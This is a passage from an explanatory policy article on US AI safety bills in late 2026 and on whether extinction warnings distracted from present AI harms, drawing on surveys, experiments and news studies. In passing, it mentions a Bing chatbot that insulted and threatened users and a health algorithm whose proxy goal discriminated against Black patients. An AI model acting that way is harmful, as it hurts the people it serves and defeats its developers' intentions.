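| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet standards set by government |

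The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the fears behind the extinction statement. It would let officials limit how fast a developer's models become more capable and require meaningful human oversight, which in effect would let them ban AI research done entirely by AI. Developers would also be liable for unintended damage their models cause to third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest flaw.

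None of the three would override stronger state laws, which may be why a majority is hard to find. The original FRONTIER Act of July had Republican sponsors and promised uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it, has not formally joined Trahan's revision. But Maloy's support shows that lawmakers don't divide neatly by party on this point. She praised the plan for leaving Utah and other states room to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

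Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if these don't pass within weeks, their sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats take over. They would then need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Trump may be less of an obstacle than his September remark suggests. According to Hashim and colleagues, his administration already does, in effect, what the MONITOR Act's system of approvals would require, but without a statute. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

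## Did talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

The three main AI bills before Congress in December 2026 are about the most advanced models. Critics had warned since March 2023 that talk of extinction would draw lawmakers' attention to such models and away from people already hurt by ordinary AI systems. Philosophers call this the distraction argument. Most people who assert or deny it do so in a sentence, without evidence, although several parts of it can be tested.

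### The critics' case

The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days all four objected. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*, was published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. It traces the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". This is an argument about responsibility, because a regulator can fine a company for what it did last year, but it's much less clear whom to hold to account for a machine that does not exist.

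Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, made the case at greater length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. Contractors also do traumatic, badly paid work labelling data so that chatbots won't produce the most toxic material. Hanna and Bender argued that the companies' own research reports steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. AI executives met Biden in the summer of 2023 and made voluntary commitments, which the two called "toothless". In their account, talk of catastrophe let companies look responsible without accepting binding duties for products already on sale.

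Hanna and Bender also dismissed OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data. They were wrong about this, since AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But their case for acting on present harms doesn't depend on that claim, because a wrongful arrest is just as wrongful when the software behind it is capable.

Some critics argued that AI companies warned of extinction because it made the products they were selling sound powerful. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. Bender was still making this argument in May 2026, when she described the warnings to the BBC as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy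 Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan raised an objection that holds even if every executive who signed was sincere. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they argued that anything people fear from a rogue AI is more likely to come first from a "rogue human" using AI. They also thought the greatest dangers of past technologies came from people who used them to gather wealth and power, and the industry leaders who signed the statement were best placed to do that again.

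### The reply

Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, thought it would be reckless either to work only on present harms or to ignore them, according to Popular Science. PBS reported his view that society can manage "urgent, ongoing harms" while it starts to address possible catastrophes.

Brauner and Chan (2023), two volunteers who helped write the statement and collect signatures, went further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They pointed out that most signatories were academics with no job in the industry, and argued that present harms and extinction share root causes. One cause is that developers can't reliably make a system do what they intend. They described a health care algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a measure of need, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. People worried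 about extinction fear a far more capable system with a badly chosen goal.

The other cause is competition without accountability. Microsoft rushed out a Bing chatbot that insulted and threatened its users. The Dutch tax authority, in the name of efficiency, relied on AI risk profiles that wrongly marked tens of thousands of families as frauds. Brauner and Chan thought independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions and public control over computing power would help with both kinds of danger.

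They conceded that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. That concession matters because monitoring the largest training runs would not have helped the Dutch families. The critics were also complaining about what this society was doing, and Hendrycks's answer is only about what a society can do.

### Three factions, or more?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders saw three camps rather than two. Their essay, republished on Schneier on Security in October 2023 as *AI Risks*, sorts people by the language they use. "Doomsayers" talk about safety and fear extinction. "Reformers" talk about ethics and fear that machines will enforce existing prejudices. "Warriors" talk about national security and the race with China, some out of conviction and some for commercial gain. Schneier and Sanders sided with the reformers and saw the quarrel as a contest over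 power and resources. Yet they also wrote that civilisation is "big enough to tackle more than one problem at a time", which is close to Hendrycks's reply.

The warriors are a useful addition because they account for the guests at the Senate's national security forum who mainly wanted more federal money. But the essay gives no faction to the accelerationists, who appear only briefly as investors fighting regulation. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) had already placed them at one of three extremes, with Marc Andreessen as their representative. Meredith Whittaker and the people worried about extinction were at the other two. Andreessen agreed with many critics of the big technology companies that fear of extinction was unscientific and that the rules it inspired could protect large firms from competitors. He concluded that everyone should build faster. The omission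 seems more serious now than it did in 2023 because Andreessen's side has since joined Trump's allies.

Schneier and Sanders also defined the doomsayers by their concern with the "far-off future". A reader objected in the comments that many people now expected human-level AI within ten years, and someone who expects that doesn't need a theory about distant generations to be worried.

Experts don't divide into clear camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each picked the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%) followed. Dangerous capabilities, the item closest to the doomsayers' fears, tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality, at 21.6%.

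### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves;
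- it leads AI companies to frame public debate around future risks;
- it leads politicians to aim legislation at future systems.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. For each effect, the philosophers asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

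Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues thought ChatGPT explained both the investment and the fear. They also accepted that executives are prominent in the debate, and attributed this to their wealth and position. Tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their products, by playing down the risks.

They found little sign of the third effect, that companies steer discussion towards the future. Their main example is Google, which withdrew an image generator in 2024 after its inaccurate and biased pictures caused an outcry. A company's response to one product's failure is thin evidence of what its lobbyists say to senators. They noted, against the fourth effect, that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

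They rejected the second premise because attention isn't always zero-sum. Worry about one danger of a technology can spread to its other dangers. But they allowed for "some" distraction. A developer who spends money on removing bias from training data, for example, may be doing nothing about extinction. They concluded that the argument is "largely unsupported".

The critics have a good answer to part of this. The philosophers' version of the first premise requires all four effects, but a critic could drop three and still argue that politicians are legislating for the wrong systems. The philosophers also often reported finding no evidence of a causal link, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. Attention to present harms may have grown after 2023, but less than it would have without the warnings. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, worked for the Future of Life Institute,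 which wrote the pause letter, though readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers. Researchers have directly tested whether such talk distracts the public. Studies of news coverage offer evidence on a related claim, that extinction crowds other risks out of the news. The evidence about lawmakers is much weaker.

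### Did it lower public concern?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

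Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

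| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
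| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about extinction distracted people, the differences for immediate harm should be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop was probably chance, because the third experiment was larger and found a small difference in the other direction. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

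These results count heavily against the idea that a frightening headline makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a year of such headlines, because by 2024 even the control group had lived through the warnings of 2023. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, since they could rate every danger a ten. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in the earlier experiments, which would show competition between risks more directly, but they dropped these from the third and based their main conclusion on the ratings.

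Some readers thought the study settled the question. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes extinction risk seriously, wrote in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Did it crowd out other news?

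Existential risks appeared in a small share of news coverage of AI's harms between January 2022 and October 2024, although Meyer thought in June 2023 that the people warding off doomsday "currently command the public A.I. narrative". For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them, and in 6.7% of those from North America. Half the articles covered societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal and rights issues, including privacy and discrimination. AI's environmental damage received the least coverage, at 1.9%, which gives some support to critics who say that a documented harm goes unnoticed.

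Outlets on the right mentioned existential risks more often than outlets on the left (9.1% versus 6.8%). The classification model was unreliable, scoring 0.60 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy across all categories, so a gap this small calls for caution.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers looked more closely at American politics, sorting 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets with a more accurate method that scored 0.90. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.7% of articles from left-wing outlets. Malicious use of AI appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% from left-wing ones.

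Right-wing outlets, surprisingly, gave more coverage than left-wing ones to discrimination and toxic content, a main concern of the reformers (36.1% against 24.9%). Right-wing outlets complained of chatbots biased against conservatives and of a Google model that drew the American founders as people of color. Left-wing outlets described mortgage software that turned down applicants of color and a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. The two sides therefore disagreed about who the victims of discrimination were, which a count of articles doesn't show. The study had no separate category for extinction and included it under system safety and failures, where right-wing outlets wrote about the end of humanity and left-wing ones about chatbots whose safeguards break easily.

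Neither study tracked coverage over time, so neither can show whether stories about bias became rarer after May 2023. An average over nearly three years could also hide a few weeks when extinction dominated coverage. The researchers counted a front-page story and a brief item equally, and they couldn't collect articles behind paywalls, which probably excluded much of what people in Washington read for work.

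### Did it displace legislation?

Present harms stayed on the agenda in 2023, when the warnings about extinction were newest. Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as the largest models, and only one of the Senate's nine forums was about doomsday. In 2024, Newsom gave a version of the critics' complaint as one reason for vetoing a bill about the largest models, saying it overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could do as much damage.

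But an agenda is a poor measure of attention. *Anthropomorphism in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the survey experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. To test whether the warnings drew Congress's attention from such harms, a researcher would have to compare hearings, staff hours and bills on discrimination or labour before and after spring 2023, and separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT.

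Legislators can also vote on only so many bills, whereas survey participants can worry about everything at once. In September 2026, at the height of the alarm over extinction, House leaders planned to use some of their few remaining days before the elections for a vote on data centres.
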